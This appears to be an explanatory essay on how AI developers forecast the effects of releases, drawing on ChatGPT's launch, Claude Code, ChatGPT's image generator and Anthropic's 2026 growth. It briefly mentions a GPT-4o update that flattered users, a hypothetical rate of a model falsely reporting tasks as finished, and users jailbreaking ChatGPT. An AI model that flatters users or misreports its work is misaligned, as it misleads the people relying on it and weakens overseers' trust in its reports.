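# How well AI developers predict the effects of their own releases

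## What a developer would have to predict before a release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models and offer them to the public as chatbots, programming tools and downloadable files. A release is any step that makes a model, an update to a model or a new product feature available to people outside the developer. Before a release, the developer has to decide how many servers to reserve, which tests to run, what safeguards to build and whether to go ahead. Each decision depends on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down.

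Some forecasts have been badly wrong. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback, and it became a mass product. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Companies also sometimes overestimate how many people will use a release.

An unwelcome effect shows a failure of forecasting only if the developer did not foresee it. If the developer foresaw the effect and released the product anyway, the decision needs explaining rather than the forecast. Similarly, a developer that takes precautions against a harm it thought merely possible has not made a false prediction if the harm never occurs. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what people in the company expected at the time, which is often poor.

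### Four things to forecast

A forecast is checkable when it names a quantity, a date, and a probability or an interval. Two people who disagree about a product can then still agree afterwards on whether the forecast came true. "Users will love the new voice feature" does not qualify. Forecasts that do might look like these, with invented numbers:

| Target | A checkable forecast | Who could check it |
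|---|---|---|
| Adoption: how many people or firms use a release, how much, and for how long | An 80 percent chance that 2 to 5 million people use the feature in the week that starts 90 days after release | The developer, from its logs; outsiders if the company publishes the count |
| Mix of uses | An 80 percent chance that 5 to 10 percent of conversations next June ask for personal advice | The developer, by sorting a sample of conversations; outsiders roughly, from surveys and public posts |
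| The model's behaviour | An 80 percent chance that the model falsely reports a task as finished in 10 to 20 of every 100,000 conversations in its first month | The developer; outside researchers approximately, with public chat data |
| Effects on society | A 30 percent chance that police in at least three countries report a fraud involving the feature within a year | Police, researchers and journalists, each with part of the data |

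A developer can count users, but a prediction of adoption must also define what counts as adoption. Ten million people opening a feature once is a different outcome from two million using it every week, and a company that set no definition beforehand can later pick the more flattering one. User counts also don't measure reception, which is how users, the press and the public respond to a release, including complaints and emotional attachment.

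The ways people use a model can change without anyone planning it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had begun to turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Outsiders cannot read the logs, but such shifts sometimes show up in public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the phenomenon. This comparison with press coverage does not show how early the developer could have seen the same thing in its own data.

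At least one developer has made checkable forecasts of its model's behaviour. OpenAI recorded in advance how often it expected 20 types of undesirable behaviour from GPT-5.4 Thinking, then compared the figures with real use (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The method, deployment simulation, takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. Outside evaluators generally lack such conversations, because they are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat for three recent models were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is accurate enough to catch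 a large misstatement by a developer but not to settle a dispute over a small one.

A developer can correctly forecast a model's behaviour and still be unprepared if it misjudges how many people will use the model. Suppose a model encourages a user's delusion in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, as the tests suggested. That would be 10 cases a day at a million daily conversations, and 500 at 50 million. New users may also have different kinds of conversations, which could change the rate. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its method, since past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

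Effects on society are the hardest to forecast and to check. Bengio and colleagues call forecasting them a central goal of risk assessment that current research greatly neglects. The effects are diffuse, and some reach people who have never used the product. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI at all. A count of frauds or suicides that involve a chatbot does not show how many would have happened without it. For narrow questions, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without access to a model. For wider ones, such as mental health, Bengio and colleagues point to drug trials, which begin with small controlled tests and expand gradually.

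### Kinds of release

How much a developer has to predict depends partly on how it releases. A general release opens a product to everyone, or to every customer. Google Cloud uses the term "general availability" for products that are ready for production use. Early access and alpha versions come first, mostly for invited testers, followed by beta and preview versions, which are often public but usually carry no guarantee of service.

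A research preview is a product released under a provisional label to collect feedback. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* places it earlier in development than a beta and warns that some features never become permanent. The label describes how finished a product is, and the audience can be any size. Anyone could try ChatGPT during its preview, but in 2026 Anthropic limited its "gated research preview" of the Claude Mythos Preview model to participants in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. Anthropic said it did not make the model generally available because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. The label is therefore weak evidence that a company expected few users.

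In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and watches what happens in between. OpenAI did this early on with GPT-2, a text generator it published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared misuse of the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and spam, and wanted time to study the smaller ones first. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse and released the largest version too. It had acted out of caution and had said it was unsure how to characterise the risk, so this was hardly a failed prediction. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's monitoring of public forums could not rule out misuse by state-backed groups.

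A developer can also widen access to a model in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a current variant, in which the company offers one underlying model as both Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses, and Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. Staging can fail if the model leaks. Stability AI planned to run its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

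Each stage replaces some guesswork with observation, but the people in the early stages are seldom typical users. A few hundred security professionals will find flaws in a model's code but reveal little about what teenagers will ask the model.

### Tests, track records and calibration

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before release. If the new model answers 940 of 1,000 prompts acceptably and the old one 920, the developer records a gain of two percentage points. That result holds for those 1,000 prompts. If none of them resembles a message from a user in distress, the score doesn't measure how well the model responds to such users.

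In an A/B test, the developer gives a randomly chosen group of real users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. If 6,200 of 10,000 people approve of the new version and 5,800 of another 10,000 approve of the old, the four-point gap very probably comes from the product, because the groups are large and were assigned at random. But the test covers only what the developer measures while it runs. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. Measures like these can miss sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because users may approve of it. Offline evaluations and A/B tests both looked good before the GPT-4o update.

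A developer can also ask how similar products fared. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster chose as comparable. If the reference class is a company's last 40 features, and 6 of them still had a million weekly users after a year, the base rate is 15 percent. A colleague who counts only the 10 of those features that launched with a new model, 4 of which met that threshold, gets 40 percent. Forecasters have to judge which set is more like the next release.

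Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities or rates and what then happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70 percent chance, about 14 of them occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so a team that gave its launch a 10 percent chance of runaway success may have been perfectly calibrated even if the launch was a runaway success. For rates of behaviour, OpenAI measures the error as a factor. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, estimates of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The company separately reports directional accuracy, which measures only whether the forecast was right that a rate would rise or fall. This is a much easier test, because a predicted rise from 10 to 15 counts as correct even if the real rate jumps to 200.

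### Selection and hindsight

People tell stories about the launches that surprised them, which distorts the record. Suppose a company releases 100 features, and its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Ten features draw ten times the expected number of users, ten draw a tenth, and 80 come out close to plan. Journalists and former employees then recount nine of the hits and one of the flops. A reader of those ten stories would conclude that the company underestimates demand nine times out of ten, when it badly underestimated demand for only ten of the 100 features. The same selection affects harms, because feared harms that don't occur don't make the news. Correcting for it would require a full list of releases, including features the company quietly removed.

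Memory adds another distortion, hindsight bias, which involves an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event (Roese and Vohs, 2012). In the classic experiment, Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), participants estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and, as Blank and colleagues recount, later had to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 percent of participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

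Later studies often ask participants to estimate simple quantities. In an example from *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, a participant guesses that humans use 30 muscles for talking, learns that the answer is 72, and then tries to recall the original guess. A participant who recalls it as 44 has moved a third of the way towards the correct answer.

Confidence in one's memory does not protect against hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes a follow-up session in which participants again judged how probable the true outcomes of several scenarios had been. Their estimates were about 11 points higher for scenarios they recognised than for scenarios that seemed new to them, and about 25 points higher where they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. The 25-point figure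 rests on only 36 responses, but it is evidence against treating a vivid recollection as a reliable one.

Someone with hindsight bias can sincerely say that nobody could have seen an outcome coming and still misremember what they themselves expected. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants' recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome, even though they rated the same outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

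After a release becomes a huge success, employees will probably remember expecting more success than they did. This makes "We thought almost nobody would use it" slightly more credible than "I always knew it would be huge". But employees may also have reasons to exaggerate their surprise. An accidental success makes a good story, and "nobody could have known" is a useful defence after a release causes harm.

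### Evidence of what a company expected

The strongest evidence is a dated forecast that someone wrote down before the outcome and could not alter afterwards. The essay *Hindsight bias* supports recording forecasts with Fischhoff's 1982 argument that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their own rules weakly, and so find little reason to change them. A document's purpose also affects how to read it, because a sales target or a figure for investors may express a hope, and a worst case in a safety review may describe something that its writers thought unlikely.

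The resources a company commits, such as the server capacity it reserves for launch day, are also evidence of what it expected. These commitments cost money and leave records that are hard to revise later, but they are hard to interpret. Capacity for 100,000 simultaneous users could mean that the company expected 100,000, that it expected 20,000 and wanted a generous margin, or that it expected a million and could not get enough chips.

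A bet between colleagues ranks lower, although its terms can imply a probability. Someone who risks $10 to win $30 if a product passes a million users presumably puts the chance at 25 percent or more. But people bet small sums for fun, and a bet reflects only the views of the people who made it. If the public learns of it through an anecdote years later, the account is little more reliable than the memory of the person telling it.

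The remaining evidence is what people recall after the outcome, in interviews, memoirs and podcasts. It is the weakest evidence and the easiest to find. A recollection is somewhat more credible if the speaker gave it soon after the launch, or if several people who have not compared notes agree. It is even more credible if it embarrasses the speaker. For example, an engineer who admits to having argued against releasing a product that then succeeded has little reason to make that up.

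## Insider accounts of launches that outgrew expectations

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. Many insiders have since described what they had expected, but almost all of these accounts are recollections given between six weeks and more than three years after the launch. Journalists repeat the same few anecdotes, so a dozen articles can be based on two or three recollections.

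### The decision to launch

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), an OpenAI team started building the chat interface that became ChatGPT in early 2022 because constant feedback from conversations would help train the company's language models. Beta testers liked it less than OpenAI had hoped, and the company turned to specialised chatbots for professionals but lacked the right data to build them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot to the public was almost a last resort. He admitted that he had doubted it would work.

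Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, based on interviews with current and former employees, that an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks. The company had a much stronger model, GPT-4, nearly ready and had planned to release it with several chatbots in early 2023. But some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted feedback that would help them improve GPT-4.

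Some of the team would have preferred to wait for GPT-4 or for a more polished product. Cofounder John Schulman made the final decision, and chief executive Sam Altman also favoured an early release, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, an oral history from the product's second anniversary. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said another reason for the early release was that OpenAI wanted practice serving a chatbot to the public before GPT-4 arrived.

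None of these motives required a large audience, since a few thousand users would have supplied feedback and tested the servers. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that the plan was to release it and study the results after the holidays, and that nobody expecting a big success would have chosen that week. Turley may be misremembering, but the launch date is certain, and it is consistent with the company expecting a quiet December.

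On OpenAI's podcast (2025), executives recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before its launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

### What the launch-day records show

The Verge's *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race* (2023) called ChatGPT's announcement a case study in underselling. In a thread that day, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Altman described an early demo with many limitations. He also predicted in the thread that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

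These records were made at the time, but they show what OpenAI wanted the public to expect, which may have been less than the company itself hoped for. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that the team did not want to oversell it as a fundamental advance (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

OpenAI referred to ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to frame the release as a product launch, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner presented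 this as part of a pattern of secrecy, but it would also be natural if management thought the launch was minor.

### The bets and the servers

The best-known evidence of low expectations is a betting pool that Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described in The Atlantic a year after the launch (quoted in Willison, 2023). According to one employee, some of the staff who knew about the release bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Hao later wrote in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the bets covered the first weekend and that the infrastructure team provided enough server capacity for 100,000 users.

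The Verge gives a somewhat different account, of a poll on the company's Slack. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called this wildly optimistic.

Brockman expected even less. Over drinks on the eve of the launch, he predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), as excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2023).

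| Reported expectation | Period | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bet of 100,000 users | First week | The Atlantic, quoted by Willison | One employee's recollection, published a year later |
| Bets on the number of users | First weekend | Hao's book | Recollections, published two and a half years later |
| Mostly 10,000 to 50,000 users | Not stated | The Verge | Recollection, two years later, of a written poll |
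| One thread with 5,000 likes | Not stated | The New York Times | Recollection of a spoken remark, published a year later |
| A tenth of the actual response | Not stated | Altman, quoted by Kahn | Recollection, six weeks later |
| Server capacity for 100,000 users | Launch | Hao's book | A commitment made at the time, known from later accounts |

The highest bet on ChatGPT's early user count was too low by a factor of about ten, and a guess of 10,000 to 50,000 was too low by a factor of 20 to 100. This holds whether the bets covered the first week or the first weekend, because ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday and its first weekend ended on the fifth day, about when it reached a million users.

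A pool in which nobody guessed above 100,000 is harder to reconcile with a poll in which somebody mentioned a million. There may have been two rounds of guessing, the person who mentioned a million may not have bet on it, or one of the memories may be wrong. A Slack poll leaves a dated record, which would settle the matter if OpenAI published it.

The guesses were single numbers, so they show what people thought most likely but not how sure they were. Someone who guessed 50,000 might still have seen a 5 percent chance of reaching a million. The replies to the optimist are better evidence of overconfidence, since they suggest that several people had mostly ruled out a million.

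If the capacity figure is right, the infrastructure team planned for the highest guesses, two to ten times what most colleagues expected. That margin was sensible, even though the forecast was bad. Demand then overwhelmed parts of the system that had little to do with AI. Brockman remembered the login system as a major bottleneck, and on OpenAI's podcast the executives recalled running out of database connections as well as graphics processors, the chips that run the model.

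In January 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked Altman when OpenAI would start selling subscriptions. Altman replied in a text message that the only real reason to rush was that "we are just so out of capacity", according to court documents reported by Gizmodo. This private, dated message shows that OpenAI still could not meet demand in the second month after launch, but not what the company had expected in November.

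### Expecting the interest to fade

Insiders also misjudged how long the excitement would last, even though they had data by then. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley recalled suspecting a broken dashboard on the first day and a local craze in Japan on the second. On the third day, Turley could see that ChatGPT was spreading widely but was sure it would die off. By the fourth, Turley thought it would change the world. The podcast's host, who was also at OpenAI then, recalled Altman saying at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would die down.

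Anyone who had watched other internet crazes might have made the same forecast. It was wrong, but the first million users were only weak evidence against it, because curiosity alone can bring in a million people once. Turley's memory of becoming certain within four days also seems suspiciously neat. If Altman's Christmas speech happened as described, the chief executive was still expecting a decline weeks later.

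Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. A widely repeated figure of 100 million came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from outside. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considered the lower number much more reliable because Similarweb's estimates draw on data from browser extensions. Neither figure counts weekly users, the measure OpenAI adopted later. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the company had more than 300 million weekly users by January 2025.

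ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. CTV News reported that OpenAI later announced it had passed a billion active users, which it had expected to do earlier in the year. Sacra puts the latest figure at 1.2 billion weekly users, citing a 2 November 2026 statement by Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products.

### What the team had to go on

Much of the evidence available in November 2022 suggested that ChatGPT would attract a small audience. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the company had offered the same basic models to software developers for almost a year and that the public had barely noticed. Schulman added that ChatGPT's abilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. But anyone could now use the model by typing into a free web page, a change the benchmarks did not measure.

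The Verge reported that OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier that year, to almost no reaction. The demonstration was a poor test of public interest because people watching a demonstration cannot ask their own questions, and much of ChatGPT's publicity after release came from users who posted their own conversations.

#### Galactica and BlenderBot

Other companies' chatbots were discouraging precedents. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew its public demo after three days because it generated false research. Teo reported in *ChatGPT just turned one* that Fedus later remembered this as happening just a week before ChatGPT's launch, though the gap was closer to two weeks.

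Galactica's reception was a good guide to the criticism ChatGPT would receive, but not to how widely it would be used. Critics attacked both models for their errors. OpenAI's staff had expected this for ChatGPT, and Schulman told Heaven that the model's tendency to fabricate had been the biggest concern before launch. Meta took Galactica down after three days because of what it wrote, so there is little evidence of how many people would have kept using it. Christina Kim, a researcher on the ChatGPT team, recalled that colleagues imagined only two possible reactions to ChatGPT, total indifference or active contempt. They had not considered that people might complain about it and still use it every day.

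#### The testers

The accounts differ most about the testers. The Verge describes about 50 friends and family members, whom Turley emailed every day. Fedus could not remember exact figures but thought about 10 percent of them used the prototype daily. Kim recalled that two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman remembers about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay. These may have been separate groups, since OpenAI also ran an early-access programme for trusted users.

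Accounts of how testers reacted also conflict. Brockman told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. Schulman told Heaven that testers had positive impressions, and Fedus said that the private beta had given the team confidence. Kahn's and Heaven's articles appeared within six weeks of each other, so faded memory probably doesn't explain the difference. Different groups of testers may have reacted differently, or Brockman may have been looking at overall numbers while Fedus was thinking of the enthusiasts.

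Even if accurate, the 10 percent figure was hard to interpret because it represented only five of 50 people. The true rate among similar users could easily have been anywhere from 4 to 21 percent. Friends of OpenAI employees were also not typical users, and daily emails from the head of product may have encouraged some of them to log in.

The betting pool was about how many people would try ChatGPT, which depended on how many heard of it, while the test measured how often people came back once they had access. The small group of heavy users was therefore little help in predicting the first week's numbers, but it was a reason to doubt that interest would fade by Christmas. According to The Verge, the team only later came to see the daily users as a sign that interest would last.

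#### What people did with the prototypes

OpenAI got clearer clues from watching what people did with its models. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that developers using the company's "playground", a web page for trying out its models, enjoyed simply talking to them, and that this gave OpenAI the idea for the demo. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview, describes a volunteer team that spent a couple of months building narrower prototypes, such as a meeting assistant and a coding tool. Each time, testers tried to use the prototype for everything else the model could do, so the team concluded that it should release something open-ended.

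That was a successful prediction about the product. OpenAI correctly judged that people wanted a general assistant, and still misjudged how many.

### Known problems at an unexpected scale

The low forecast of adoption mattered for safety because OpenAI assessed ChatGPT's risks as those of a research preview. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that the team did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk. Testing had found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that the underlying GPT-3.5 models already produced. Agarwal said that "it felt fine" for a research preview. Schulman described a similar standard, saying ChatGPT was ready to release if it was more factual and safer than models already available.

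This comparison covers how the model behaves in a single conversation and leaves out the number of conversations. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity made many known issues critical. Users soon found jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Agarwal and Leike both insisted that OpenAI had known these were possible, which is plausible, since staff had tried to break the model before the launch. The company released it anyway, but expected far fewer people to exploit the problem.

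Some reactions surprised the team. Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and thought better choices in collecting training data could have reduced the problem. Turley had expected a strictly practical tool and did not foresee how many people would use it for fun. By contrast, the team thought users would probably want a way to return to old conversations, but launched without one, and this was the first feature users requested.

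### Insiders who expected more

Only the unnamed optimist on Slack is on record as having predicted a million users in five days, but several people did expect more than the betting pool implies. In January 2023 Altman said that "one order of magnitude less" of everything would have been the expected result. That would mean 100,000 users in the first five days, the same as the highest bet, and about 3 million in the first two months, which would still have been a success by the standards of earlier chatbots. However, Altman was talking loosely about hype, and after six weeks he may have remembered expecting more than he actually had.

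Schulman expected the product to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to reach the mainstream. Fedus says the beta test gave him some confidence, though he also thought any general-purpose chatbot was unlikely to succeed. Both positions are moderate, which is consistent with Schulman's having argued for an early release.

The executives who feared a rival's launch must have believed that chatbots could matter, so Roose's report of their concern is some evidence that they had higher expectations than the staff who placed bets. However, they may have been worried about prestige or GPT-4's reception rather than about losing millions of users to a competitor.

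Unusually, Brockman's public statements about the launch span more than three years. In early 2023 Brockman admitted to doubts about ChatGPT, telling Forbes in a passage Willison quotes that none of the staff had been "that enamored" of it. On the first anniversary Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. In the 2026 interview Brockman recalled being certain that GPT-4 would change the world, and described "my prediction error" as failing to see that people would love the weaker GPT-3.5. Several insiders explain the error by saying that staff who had become used to GPT-4 saw mainly the older model's flaws.

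The admission of doubt is credible because it came early and is unflattering to the speaker. The claimed certainty about GPT-4 calls for more caution, because it recasts a failure to foresee demand as an error about timing, and the available statements of it date from after GPT-4's success. But OpenAI already had GPT-4 and planned to release chatbots with it, so the company evidently expected some demand in 2023.

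### Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code lets the company's Claude models read, write and run code on a user's computer. It too began without a launch plan. Boris Cherny built it as a side project in an experimental division of the company, and engineers across Anthropic adopted it over several months. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had asked whether Cherny was forcing the engineers to use it.

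The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter published more precise figures in *How Claude Code is built* (2025). When Cherny released a version to colleagues in November 2024, about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and half by the fifth day. The team then debated whether to release it publicly, because a tool that made Anthropic's own engineers faster could be an advantage worth keeping. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff had feared that their chatbot was not useful enough.

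Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. According to Anthropic, the product's run rate (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $500 million by September 2025, reached $1 billion in November, and was above $2.5 billion by February 2026.

Internal use foretold this demand, at least in direction. At OpenAI, internal opinion had pointed the wrong way. The two cases differ in at least three respects:

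- Anthropic's engineers resembled the intended customers, since both wrote software for a living. OpenAI's researchers were very unlike the students and office workers who took up ChatGPT.
- Anthropic could observe behaviour. Its engineers had other tools and kept choosing this one, whereas the reports from OpenAI mostly concern what staff thought of the model's answers.
- OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4, which made the product they were about to release look poor. There is no report of a much better coding tool inside Anthropic that would have had the same effect.

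The internal figures did not show how much companies would pay for the product. Because they came from programmers, they also could not show that other people would want it. By January 2026, people with no programming background were using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants, according to *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for non-programmers, which Cherny's team built in about a week and a half. The company had correctly predicted that the product would appeal to programmers, but it learned about its other users by watching what they did with it.

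Claude Code is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, and Anthropic may have had other popular internal tools that found no customers. The question Amodei reportedly asked suggests that such rapid internal uptake was unusual there, which makes the existence of such tools less likely, but Cherny recounted it after the product had become famous. Anthropic's logs from late 2024 would be much better evidence.

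### ChatGPT's image generator

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and again underestimated demand, this time for a product that already had hundreds of millions of users. Turley, the product chief, called it a "mini ChatGPT moment" on the company's podcast. The team had expected people to like the feature, but it was one of about 20 things they were launching. Turley recalled that around 5 percent of India's internet users tried it over one weekend. Turley also misjudged how people would use it, in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. Turley had expected jokes and memes, and was surprised by how many people made slides or planned home improvements.

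On 26 March, the day after OpenAI released its new image generator, Altman posted that the images were far more popular than expected, even though expectations had been pretty high, and that free users would have to wait for access. The next day he announced temporary limits on use because the company's graphics processors were "melting", and said that free users would soon get three images a day. OpenAI later reported that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week.

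Altman wrote his first post after demand was already visible, so he was still recalling his forecast, though from only a day or so earlier. The delay for free users is stronger evidence. OpenAI had announced that free users would get the feature at launch, but had to withdraw the offer within a day because it lacked the capacity.

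## Growth plans and launch targets compared with results

Companies also put their expectations into revenue targets, investor projections and contracts for computing power, but they rarely publish these. Most become public through leaks or when executives explain a shortage.

### Anthropic's tenfold plan

In spring 2026 Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use Claude because it was short of computing power. Dario Amodei explained at a developer conference on 6 May that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 over a year. The company had planned for "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*.

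By this account, tenfold growth was the top of the planned range. But in a Bloomberg interview published on 17 June, Amodei said that "10x a year is what we expect", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Two earlier records support the May version. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) reported internal targets for Anthropic's 2026 run rate of $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case. The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so these targets meant growing 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had bought enough computing power to "capture pretty strong upside worlds", though not "the full 10x a year". Tenfold growth was therefore an optimistic scenario. Amodei may have worded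 the June statement loosely, or his memory may have shifted towards the outcome.

The gap between planned and actual growth depends on whether it is measured over a quarter or a year. Growth compounds, so the annual growth multiple is the quarterly multiple raised to the fourth power. In the table, quarterly growth is calculated from annual rates, starting from a run rate of $9 billion.

| Growth over a year | Growth in one quarter | Run rate after one quarter | Actual growth divided by planned growth |
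|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (base target) | 1.22-fold | $11 billion | 2.4 |
| Tenfold (top of the planned range) | 1.78-fold | $16 billion | 1.7 |
| 80-fold (what Amodei reported) | 2.99-fold | $27 billion | |

The last row fits the run rates that VentureBeat lists, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. VentureBeat also wrote that growth had exceeded Anthropic's forecasts by a factor of eight, which would be true only if the pace had lasted all year. Within the quarter, demand was about 1.7 times what the tenfold scenario implied. The headline *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is further off, since the company roughly tripled in that time.

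Growth then slowed to a 4.6-fold annual pace, with quarterly revenue rising about 47 percent between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Tenfold may still turn out to be a good description of 2026 as a whole. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates a run rate of $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. Steady tenfold growth would have produced about $61 billion by the end of October and $90 billion by the end of December. Much of the growth came in the first few months, before the servers to support it were ready.

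### Why a good forecast can still lead to a shortage

A company that runs out of capacity may have underestimated demand, or it may have forecast demand well but bought less capacity than it would probably need because spare capacity is expensive.

Suppose a company has to fix next year's capacity now. Let Co be the cost of a unit of capacity that nobody uses, and Cu the cost of a unit that customers want and the company lacks, which is mainly lost profit. Let F be the probability that demand stays within the planned capacity. One more unit then wastes Co with probability F and saves Cu with probability 1 − F. Adding units pays until the expected waste, Co × F, equals the expected saving, Cu × (1 − F). Solving for F gives:

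F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If an unused unit costs three times as much as a missing one, F is 1/4, and the company should plan for the 25th percentile of demand. Demand will then exceed the plan three times in four, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

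For example, suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units, each unused unit costs $3 and each missing unit costs $1. Planning for 150 units, the middle of the range, costs $50 on average, while planning for 125 units costs $37.50. An outsider who saw this company run short year after year might conclude that its forecasters were poor, when the company was minimising its average costs.

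Amodei defended Anthropic's plan in similar terms in June. He said planning for 80-fold growth "would not have been rational", because a company that prepared for it and grew only tenfold would have one-eighth of the demand it had paid to serve. This explains why Anthropic was willing to risk a shortage, but not why demand exceeded the whole range it had planned for. Amodei also described the growth as faster than Anthropic had ever anticipated. Anthropic seems to have both planned cautiously and made a forecasting error, but one surprising quarter is too little evidence to judge its calibration.

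### The cost of buying too much

Amodei had warned about overbuying before the shortage, so the argument was not just an excuse made afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that Amodei saw a "real dilemma" in December 2025, because data centres can take several years to set up and nobody knew how quickly AI's economic value would grow.

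According to the interview with Patel, which Fortune (2026) covered in mid-February, Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring that to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company would have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei said nothing could save it from bankruptcy if it committed to $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue reached only $800 billion. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or reaching $1 trillion a year late, would have the same result.

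The simple formula uses the same cost for every unused unit. But a large surplus can bankrupt the company, not just reduce its profits as a small one would, which is a reason to plan even lower than the figure the formula gives.

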